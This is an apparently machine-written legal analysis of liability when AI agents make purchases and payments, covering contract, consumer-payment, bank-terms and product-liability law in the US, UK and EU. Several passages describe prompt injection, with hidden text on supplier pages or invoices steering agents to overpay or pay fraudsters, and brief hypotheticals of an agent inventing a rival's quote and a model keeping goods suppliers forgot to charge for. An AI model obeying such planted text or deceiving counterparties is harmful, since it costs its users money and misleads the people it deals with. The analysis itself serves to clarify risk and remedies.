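Well before language models began buying things, courts had to decide what a program's owner "knew". In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades that were automated on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the market data that filled its order book. B2C2's program then fell back on a price its programmer had chosen for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate.

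The fault also made Quoine's software treat some customers' loans as undersecured, so it automatically bought ether for those customers at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority disagreed, because the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would never trade at such a price, which wasn't a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 also lacked the required knowledge. Because its program did only what its programmer had written it to do, the judges examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if market data failed, not to exploit someone's error.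 Quoine had therefore broken its contract, since its own terms made completed trades irreversible.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and in his view such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10, but nobody chooses the price a purchasing agent will accept. The developer trained the model, the provider added tools and the deployer wrote a general instruction, perhaps months earlier. The agent might accept an offer in one run and refuse it in the next. Usually, neither the developer, the provider nor the deployer will have known about a particular price.

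This could let a buyer profit from mistakes that its agent detects. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), a shop accidentally listed a S$3,854 printer at S$66. Six people ordered 1,606 of them, and the court held the contracts void because the buyers knew about the error. Suppose a supplier lists an $833 set of blades at $8.33, and a manufacturer's agent logs that the price is probably a typing error before ordering forty sets. Under the majority's approach, the contract might be binding because no human at the manufacturer knew about the error, even though the agent had spotted it just as the printer buyers had. The risk is realistic, since GPT-6 Sol kept goods in a simulation that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

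A court could treat the log as evidence of what the manufacturer knew, but a model's stated reasoning may not match its actual reasoning, and a deployer could avoid creating such evidence by keeping no logs. Mance's question seems easier to answer, because anyone who knows what blades cost would see that $8.33 is a mistake, whatever the agent wrote down. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to his approach, because it covers what a party could reasonably be expected to have known.

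### When an agent makes a false promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

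The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract on new terms, and other courts don't have to follow its decision. But the reasoning would help the manufacturer if a supplier's chatbot promised returns within 60 days and the supplier then insisted on 14. The claim would be weaker if the manufacturer's agent had also retrieved the written terms, because relying on the chatbot would then look less reasonable.

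The same principle can work against the manufacturer. If its agent invents a rival's quote and the supplier gives a discount because of it, the supplier may be able to cancel the sale. Common-law courts can allow this even when the false statement was innocent, so the supplier may succeed even if nobody at the manufacturer knew the quote was false.

More recent case law offers little guidance on purchases by language-model agents. The Ninth Circuit viewed Perplexity's assistant as the customer's tool, which fits the rules on attribution, but the court didn't decide whether a purchase is binding.

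### The forty orders and an unwanted clause

The manufacturer's forty overpriced orders are contracts, because the manufacturer set up the agent, the orders were within the limit and the supplier accepted them. Article 8 of the Model Law might not help, since the manufacturer expected its agent to buy blades from a known supplier for $1,000, and only the reason for the choice was unexpected.

The law on fraud is more promising. The hidden text told the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable when they were available. The supplier might argue that it deceived no one because no person read the text. An English judge considered a similar argument in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007) and saw no objection in principle to treating a false statement to a machine as fraud. In that case, someone had entered a discount code for customers who didn't qualify, and Renault's computer had processed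 the orders. If a court took this view, the manufacturer could cancel the orders and return unused blades, or keep the blades and claim the $6,700 it overpaid. It would have to prove that the supplier was responsible for the text.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent buys one set of blades for $833 and accepts the supplier's standard terms. One clause requires the manufacturer to buy all its blades from this supplier for three years or pay a $20,000 exit fee. The manufacturer has clearly bought the blades, but it could challenge the clause.

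English courts don't enforce a particularly harsh or unusual standard term unless the party relying on it did enough to draw attention to it. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1989), a photo library couldn't collect an exorbitant late fee set out in the small print of its delivery note. Under a related rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a standard term isn't part of the contract if the party offering it had reason to believe the other side would have refused the deal had it known the term was there. Not every US state follows this rule.

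Both rules developed because people don't read standard terms. An AI agent may process every word, so the supplier could argue that the manufacturer had full notice. But the agent had instructions to buy blades, and nobody with power to make a three-year commitment saw the clause. Much would depend on how the deal looked to the supplier. If the agent had negotiated a 15% discount in return for exclusivity, the supplier could reasonably think that the manufacturer wanted it. If the clause was on page nine of the terms for a single set of blades, the supplier would have much less reason to think so.

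| What the agent did | What the supplier knew | Is the manufacturer bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered one set at the market price with nobody watching | Nothing unusual | Yes |
| Ordered two sets because it misread the stock records | Nothing unusual | Yes |
| Ordered 400 sets instead of the usual one | Enough to suspect a mistake | Possibly not |
| Overpaid because an outsider had hidden text on a comparison site | Nothing about the text | Yes |
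| Overpaid because the supplier had hidden the text | Everything | Yes, unless it cancels for fraud |
| Accepted the exclusivity clause with an $833 order | Probably that a buyer wouldn't want it | To the order, but perhaps not to the clause |

### What a business can write into its supplier terms

A manufacturer that deals regularly with a supplier can settle many of these questions beforehand in a framework agreement that governs all their later orders. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting such terms for the European Law Institute, together with UNCITRAL. Their working draft of May 2026, which the institute hasn't adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice among them would matter to the manufacturer.

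| An outcome is unexpected if it | The forty overpriced orders | The exclusivity clause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Only if the contract has a price limit | Yes, if the contract allows agents to place only single orders |
| Is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Arguable | Probably |
| Departs from the limits or goals the user set, in line with the contract | Probably, if the goal was the lowest price | Yes, if the goal was only to buy blades |

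The first definition is the easiest to apply, because both sides can read the contract. A supplier has good reason to resist the third, because it may not be able to see how the manufacturer set up its agent.

The draft also lets the parties list which systems may place orders. In one version, a party that uses an unlisted system is bound by what that system does, must compensate the other side for any loss, and may lose the right to claim that an outcome was unexpected. If the list names a particular model, a routine update could leave the manufacturer using an unlisted system. The parties can avoid this by describing what the system must be able to do, which the draft also allows.

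For the blade purchases, a few specific terms would do most of the work:

- An agent's order binds the buyer only if the unit price is no more than 10% above the agreed price list.
- The framework agreement overrides any terms on a website or in an email, and only a named manager can change it.
- The supplier must ask the manager to confirm any order more than five times the usual size.
- The buyer can cancel an agent's order within one working day unless the goods have shipped.
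- The supplier promises not to place instructions to AI systems in its pages or messages.

The price term would have made all forty orders non-binding, and the second term would have kept out the exclusivity clause. The second term should name the manager, because an agent that can produce an electronic signature may be able to satisfy a rule that changes must be "in writing and signed". In the United States, the confirmation rule can also have legal effect under section 10 of UETA. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in messages and only one followed it, that party can cancel an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. A court might not treat an agent's bad judgement as such an error, so the contract should say what happens if the supplier doesn't ask for confirmation.

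Contract terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, so they don't help with a supplier the agent has just found online, although a marketplace could impose similar terms on all its members. They also can't remove every legal protection. Under UETA, for example, the parties can't contract out of the general law of mistake or an individual's right to correct an error.

### The EU's proposal for consumers

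A family can't negotiate a framework agreement with an airline. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, warned in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current rules assume human decisions and need updating for contracts that AI makes or changes on its own. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, addresses this problem, but it applies only between businesses and consumers, so it wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

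Article 26 would govern businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts on their behalf. This includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the rules would apply even if the user approves every purchase, so they would probably cover OpenAI's Wallet if it came to Europe.

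On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. The business would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. A consumer who lets the agent act alone would keep the usual consumer rights.

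A stricter rule applies to conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose full autonomy. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscription could buy without asking, while one funded by commission would have to get confirmation each time. This gives providers a reason to drop commissions.

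If the airline had paid a commission in the holiday example, the rule would have given the family a chance to see the wrong dates before the agent booked, though the approval experiments suggest that many people would click through without checking. The rule also wouldn't cover a bias that nobody pays for, such as favouring the first offer received. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so an agent could probably still add travel insurance without following these steps.

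EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that any breach of the new duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and that the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. But the duties in Article 26 fall on the business that offers the agent, so fining that business wouldn't in itself cancel a ticket bought from an airline that did nothing wrong.

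The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well when AI agents are involved. Until something like it becomes law, the family's position depends mostly on ordinary contract and consumer law, under which the agent's bookings generally count as the family's own.

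## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment its user did not want?

If a user gives an agent access to an account and the agent overspends, the user usually bears the loss. If a thief steals that access and makes the payment, a consumer can usually recover most of the money from the bank, but a business often can't. The law is least clear when a fraudster tricks the agent into paying.

Payment law decides when a bank has to return money that has left an account. It mostly asks whether the account holder authorised the payment, not whether the purchase was a good one. Suppose the family planning a holiday gives an agent a $5,000 budget and the login to its bank account. Three things could go wrong:

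- The agent overspends and books a real holiday for $6,200.
- A fraudster tricks the agent into paying $1,800 to a fake hotel.
- A thief breaks into the provider's computers, steals the family's login and transfers $3,000 to another account.

### What makes a transfer unauthorised in US law?

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who pay from a bank account, including by debit card. The detailed rules, in Regulation E, cover only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so they do not protect business accounts.

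The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, treats a transfer as unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

A major exception applies when the consumer gave the person who made the transfer a card, PIN or other means of access to the account. The transfer then doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. Under the commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if someone such as a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. If a mother lends her son her debit card for $50 of groceries and he spends $400, she can't reclaim the other $350 from the bank.

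If the law treats an agent like the son, the family must pay the full $6,200 for the holiday. Even if the law doesn't, the family might have to pay, because a holiday it can still take is a benefit. The exception ends only when the consumer tells the bank, so switching the agent off in the provider's app may not be enough.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a company or a government agency. Software is neither, so the family could argue that the exception doesn't apply because they never gave their login to another person.

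This argument fails because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also uses the word "person". If the agent isn't a person, no "person other than the consumer" made the payment, so the transfer wasn't unauthorised. A court would probably treat the agent as the family's tool and the payment as the family's own, much as contract law does.

The bank could also argue that the person with access is the agent's provider, since a company counts as a person. If the agent runs on the provider's servers with the family's login, the family has arguably given the provider the means of access, and the exception applies. The family pays for the overspending either way, but if the provider is the person with access, the family has a clearer way to end its liability, which is to tell the bank to stop accepting the provider's transfers. Regulation E provides no equivalent for a consumer's own tool, although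 a bank that knew an agent was out of control would have little excuse for continuing to pay.

Lawyers differ on how clearly the law assigns these losses. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls the question between user and bank "largely settled". In its view, users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for the resulting payments unless they told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Goodwin's view seems right when an agent overspends, but less certain when someone has deceived or hacked the agent.

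### The same trick with opposite results

Hidden text on the fake hotel's web page could persuade the agent to pay $1,800 itself, or to send the family's bank login to the fraudster, who then transfers the same amount. The family loses $1,800 to the fraudster either way, but it will probably get the money back only if the fraudster made the transfer.

The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, which explains the rules to banks, covers a case close to the stolen login. If a consumer shares her account details with a third party such as a merchant or lender, and a criminal hacks the third party and uses the details to send money, the CFPB classes the transfer as unauthorised. Likewise, the exception for access a consumer has given doesn't apply when she reveals her login to a caller posing as her bank, because the caller got it by fraud.

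When the agent pays the fake hotel, it uses access it was supposed to have. The bank would compare this with a customer who falls for a fake website and pays it herself. Regulation E generally doesn't treat her payment as unauthorised, because she initiated it. The family could reply that the fraudster, who had no authority to make the payment, initiated it by using the agent as an instrument. That is a fair reading of the text, but the fraudster never had access to the account. The CFPB's answers on fraud date from 2021 and don't discuss manipulated software. The family would probably lose, although the Act requires the bank to prove in court that the transfer was authorised.

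If the transfer was unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Section 1005.6 of Regulation E sets these limits:

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most she has to bear |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or code | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
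| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later transfers that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented |

Suppose the family learns on Monday that a thief has its login and has taken $200. If it tells the bank on Tuesday, it bears $50. If it waits until Saturday and the thief takes another $1,000 on Friday, it bears $500 and the bank bears the other $700.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. According to the CFPB, even a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection, so a bank can't make the family bear more of the loss because it thinks connecting an agent was reckless. The bank also has to investigate each complaint reasonably. The CFPB found that one institution had failed to do so when it automatically rejected disputes from customers who had dealt with the merchant before. A bank that rejected every dispute involving an agent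 could also be found to have failed this duty.

### Why a credit card is safer

Regulation Z limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably has such authority, so the family would probably still have to pay for the $6,200 holiday.

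The credit card helps much more with the fake hotel. Under Regulation Z, a consumer can dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The fake hotel provides no room, so the family can reclaim the $1,800 without proving that the payment was unauthorised. The family couldn't use this rule against a real hotel that was forty minutes from the beach but provided the room it had described.

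The card networks' guarantees go further than the law. The Consumer Bankers Association says the major networks relieve cardholders of all liability for unauthorised transactions on both debit and credit cards. They also offer extra chargeback rights, which let the cardholder's bank reverse a payment at the merchant's expense. But the guarantee covers only unauthorised transactions, so it might not help a cardholder who gave the agent permission to use the card.

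Merchants bear many of these losses. The card issuer has to credit the customer after a reasonable investigation, and in practice it recovers the money from the merchant. A merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Goodwin expects some customers to claim that they never accepted a purchase when they merely dislike their agent's choice. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket matches the customer's instructions, but the customer could say that a usable connection was an obvious condition. If the airline loses the dispute, it pays for the mistake even though the agent was someone else's software.

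An agent looking for the lowest price could also give up the cardholder's protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may send payments through new systems outside the card networks, such as stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. If this saved 2% on an $1,800 hotel booking, the family would gain $36 but lose its chance to reverse the payment, which is a bad trade if the chance of a fake hotel or similar failure is above 2%. A signed mandate that lists the permitted cards can prevent the switch.

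### How a business can lose money nobody authorised

When the manufacturer pays a supplier by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. All 50 US states have adopted this model law in nearly the same form. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment.

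Section 4A-202 also requires the bank to have followed any written restriction the customer placed on its payments. If the manufacturer tells the bank in writing to pay only five listed accounts and the bank pays a sixth, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to keep the money. The restriction has to reach the bank in time and be consistent with the bank's agreement with the manufacturer.

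Section 4A-203 shifts the loss back to the bank if the customer proves that the thief didn't get in through anyone the customer had entrusted with payments or through a source the customer controlled. A manufacturer that had given its login to an agent would find this difficult to prove. If the thief took the login from the provider's servers, the bank would argue that the manufacturer had entrusted the provider with its payments.

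A fraudulent invoice is also dangerous because banks often process transfers by account number. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024) states that the security procedure "is not intended to detect errors in the contents of my instruction". The recipient's bank may credit the account with the given number even if it belongs to someone other than the named recipient. If hidden text made the agent change a supplier's account number but keep its name, the money could go to the fraudster without either bank breaking its rules. Once Citibank has executed the transfer, the customer can cancel it only if Citibank and the recipient's bank both agree.

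Article 4A would give the manufacturer no remedy for the forty overpriced orders, because the agent had authority to make each payment. The manufacturer would have to seek its $6,700 from the supplier or from someone responsible for the agent.

A business credit card gives the manufacturer better protection against theft. Regulation Z's $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use applies to business cards too, although a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. The legal right to dispute charges for undelivered goods covers only consumer credit, so a business depends on the card networks' chargeback rules when goods don't arrive.

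### US banks restrict agents, then change their terms

In October 2026, several large US banks said they would stop outside agents from moving customers' money. JPMorgan Chase announced its policy on its third-quarter results call, warning that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Albu reports that the bank will keep outside agents off its systems until it has built tools to protect customers. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. It also wanted to avoid customers being unable to trace money an agent had moved.

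Citi said outside agents couldn't log into customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers could still give certain companies read-only access. Charles Schwab took a similar position the same week and was blocking Meta's Muse agent dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi changed its terms in the week of 16 November, after JPMorgan and PNC changed theirs. Citizens Bank also changed its terms. Under Citi's new terms, if a customer gives an outside agent access to an account, the bank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act. The customer is responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

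Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarizes an agreement that took effect on 24 November. It tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. The full agreement is firmer than this summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

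Truist, another large bank, will follow on 14 January 2027. According to Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, agents may connect only through a method the bank has approved, and it hasn't approved any agent or outside AI platform. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Truist may treat the agent's instructions as authorised, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes the login or tells the bank to stop.

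When an agent overspends, the November terms mostly apply a rule the banks had already written for human helpers. Before the November change, Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* made customers who shared a password responsible for a third party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use an account, including transactions "you did not want or intend".

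### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

The banks say they are protecting customers and waiting for clear liability rules. Their concern about liability is reasonable, because a bank can't see what a customer told an agent to do, and it may have to refund the customer if a thief takes over the account.

Banks also have a lot to lose if agents start looking for better interest rates. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. A family that moved $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined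 annual earnings.

Critics can therefore see the restrictions as a way to keep cheap deposits. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle money, Smart Cash, which fits this suspicion. But it also fits the bank's stated reason, since the bank can secure its own tool more easily than an outsider's. The critics would have stronger evidence if a bank still kept outside agents away from deposits after courts or regulators had settled who pays for the agents' mistakes.

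The motive also matters to regulators because cheap deposits help banks fund loans. The Apollo economist warned that losing them rapidly could affect the wider financial system. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

### Can a bank make a consumer pay for a hack?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement from waiving a right it gives consumers. According to the CFPB, a contract that tries to restrict those rights beyond what the law allows also violates the Act. Whether a bank's terms on agents are valid therefore depends on what went wrong.

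For overspending, the terms probably change little, because the family would probably have to pay under Regulation E anyway.

Terms that make consumers pay for hacks are much harder to defend. If a thief steals the family's login from the agent's provider and makes a transfer, the case closely resembles the CFPB's example of a hacked third party. The family's loss should then be $50 or $500 if it reports the theft in time, and a contract can't raise it to $3,000. Terms also conflict with Regulation E if they hold customers responsible for an outside company's transfers after the customers have told the bank to stop accepting them.

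The case is less clear when a hacker takes control of a logged-in agent without copying any credentials. The bank could argue that the payment was made by the agent it was told to trust, while the family could argue that the hacker made it without authority. The CFPB's guidance favours the family, because it treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief hacks into a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet.

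Banks can reduce the conflict by adding words such as Truist's "subject to applicable law". Those words may keep a term legal, but customers who read that they are responsible for everything their agent does may not realise they can still claim a refund. The manufacturer has less legal protection, because the ban on waivers covers only consumers.

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly examining banks' liability policies for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers.

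### An invoice with hidden instructions in the UK

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business uses an agent to pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent follows the instruction without the owner clicking on anything or approving the payment.

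UK law offers the business two possible ways to recover the money. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the bank must promptly refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, but customers can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. The bank would say that the business gave that consent when it told the agent to pay its invoices.

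The business could reply that it never agreed to pay a stranger. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from permission to choose who gets paid. If the business gave only the narrower permission and can prove it, for example with a signed mandate that lists the suppliers' accounts, its case looks fairly strong. If it only connected the agent to its email and bank account, the bank's case is better. RUSI notes that the rules don't specify which permission a customer gives by setting up an agent.

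The UK's compulsory refund scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer, may not cover the business's loss. The scheme, which began in October 2024, covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. It requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated only software.

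The business would argue that deceiving its agent amounts to deceiving the business. *Renault v FleetPro*, the English case about false statements to a computer, gives this some support, but it didn't concern the meaning of the refund scheme. The scheme also lets banks refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a warning. UK banks often warn a payer when an account number doesn't match the recipient's name. If the agent received such a warning and paid anyway, the bank might treat this as the owner's negligence, even though the owner never saw the warning.

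The choice between the two rules also affects how much the business recovers. When the fraud scheme began, banks could deduct up to £100 from each refund. The business would recover all of a £900 invoice if the payment was unauthorised, and at least £800 under the fraud scheme. It would get nothing if its bank persuaded the ombudsman or a court that the owner had authorised the payment without being deceived. RUSI describes this as a grey area, where neither set of rules may cover the payment because it is too "authorised" for one and not human enough for the other.

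### What the EU's reform would change

In the EU, a 2015 directive on payment services still governs refunds. As in the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented, and the bank must refund an unauthorised one. The payer may bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login, or all of it if the payer was grossly negligent. The directive gives no general right to a refund when a fraudster persuades someone to pay.

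Under EU law, companies that start payments from a customer's account at another bank, called payment initiation services, need a regulator's permission, and an agent's provider may need it too. If such a service makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The family would therefore not have to work out which company had failed before getting its money back.

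The EU is replacing the 2015 directive. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The regulation, which will apply only after a transition period, would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and tell the bank. It isn't clear that this would cover the invoice in RUSI's example, because there the fraudster poses as a supplier and deceives an agent.

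### The likely result for each kind of payment

The table gives the likely position before anyone sues the agent's provider or developer. It assumes that the user reports the problem quickly.

| Payment method | The agent overspends | A fraudster tricks the agent into paying | A thief steals the login or card details |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer's bank transfer | Consumer | Probably the consumer | Bank, except for up to $50 |
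| US consumer's debit card | Consumer | Probably the consumer, unless the network's chargeback rules help | Bank or merchant, usually in full |
| US consumer's credit card | Probably the consumer | Merchant's side, if nothing arrives | Card issuer or merchant, usually in full |
| US business's bank transfer | Business, unless the bank ignored a written restriction | Business, with the same exception | Often the business, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure |
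| UK consumer's or very small business's bank transfer | Probably the payer | Unsettled under both sets of rules | Bank, unless the payer was grossly negligent |
| EU consumer's bank transfer | Probably the payer | Probably the payer, if the consent covered the payment | Bank, except for up to €50, unless the payer was grossly negligent |

A user can reduce the loss in every row by limiting what the agent can reach. The family could give its agent a card token with a $5,000 limit instead of its bank login. If the manufacturer needs to pay by transfer, it could open a separate account for the agent, keep $5,000 in it with no overdraft, and give the bank a written list of permitted payees. A thief who stole the agent's login could take at most $5,000 before the manufacturer next topped up the account.

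## When are the developer and the deployer liable for harm?

A user who can't get money back from a bank or merchant can try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent or trained its model. The law gives much more help to people whom an agent has injured than to people who have only lost money. The deployer can also be sued, for instance if its agent lies to a supplier or orders blades that shatter and hurt someone.

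The obvious defendant for the manufacturer's forty overpriced orders is the supplier that hid text on its page. If the supplier is bankrupt or abroad, or the manufacturer cannot prove who wrote the text, the manufacturer would have four ways to claim its $6,700 from someone else.

| Route | What the manufacturer must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The provider broke a promise, and this caused the loss | The provider may have promised little, and the developer probably promised the manufacturer nothing |
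| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and caused the loss by carelessness | Several companies contributed, and courts often reject claims for lost money alone |
| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or damage | Nobody was hurt and nothing broke |
| Responsibility for another's acts | Someone working for the defendant committed a wrong | Software isn't a person, so it can't commit one |

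A contract claim is usually the manufacturer's best option, because contract law compensates for lost money and often doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the provider promised that its agent would never pay more than 10% above a price list, the provider broke that promise on the first order, however careful it was. If it promised only to use reasonable care, the manufacturer has to show what the provider did wrong. The contract may also cap what the provider has to pay.

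### Proving carelessness in a long chain

In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the state's liability law. Ordinary care depends partly on the cost of precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a careful person takes a precaution if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent.

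Suppose 1,000 manufacturers use the same agent, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing $6,700 to a rigged page. Their expected losses total $134,000 a year. If a $30,000 filter for hidden text would prevent a third of these losses, it would save customers about $45,000 a year, which is more than its price, so a provider that leaves it out looks careless.

But each customer also has to prove that the missing filter caused its own loss, normally by showing that this is more likely than not. Suppose an expert shows the rigged page to the agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The agent obeys the hidden text 90 times without the filter and 60 times with it. The filter would have prevented 30 failures in 90, or 33%, so the claim fails. In general, if the failure rate is p₀ without a safeguard and p₁ with it, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented a particular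 failure is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

This assumes that the safeguard never causes a failure. The result exceeds one half only if the safeguard more than halves the failure rate. A provider could therefore be careless towards all 1,000 customers, and none of them could prove that its carelessness caused their loss.

Even this calculation is possible only if a log preserved the rigged page and the developer still offers the version of the model that the agent used. The provider can also argue that the developer trained a model that was too easy to manipulate, and both can argue that the manufacturer should have reviewed its orders more than once a month.

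The manufacturer's own carelessness could reduce its compensation. A check on the average of ten prices would have cost less than $12 a year and stopped the agent after ten orders, preventing about $5,000 of the loss. At a 2% annual risk, the expected saving is $100 a year, well above the cost of the check. A court might therefore find that the manufacturer was careless to omit it, and limit its claim to the $1,700 it would have lost even with the check.

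Carelessness isn't always hard to prove when the chain is long. If nobody at the manufacturer checks whether new blades fit the machine, and one shatters and injures a visitor, the visitor can sue the manufacturer for skipping the check without having to explain why the agent chose those blades.

The forty orders are harder because they caused pure economic loss. US and English courts usually don't award damages for this in negligence unless the defendant took on a special responsibility, for example by giving advice it knew the claimant would rely on. Jake Moffatt, who was misled by Air Canada's chatbot, recovered his money because careless false statements are an exception. A provider that advertises its agent as an expert buyer might have taken on a similar responsibility. Within Europe, French law has no general bar on such claims, while German negligence law mainly protects interests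 such as health and property.

### The EU makes software a product

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Agents already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, which can happen through a software update.

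Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud. The directive can make several companies liable for the same harm:

- **The agent's provider:** It counts as the maker of the product. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.
- **The model's developer:** It can be liable for a defective component if the provider built the model into the agent and the model made the agent defective.
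- **The importer or authorised representative:** Either can be liable if the maker is outside the EU.
- **A company that substantially modifies the agent:** It takes on a maker's liability if it then sells the agent or puts it into service. A deployer that connected its purchasing agent to the controls of a cutting machine might fall into this group.

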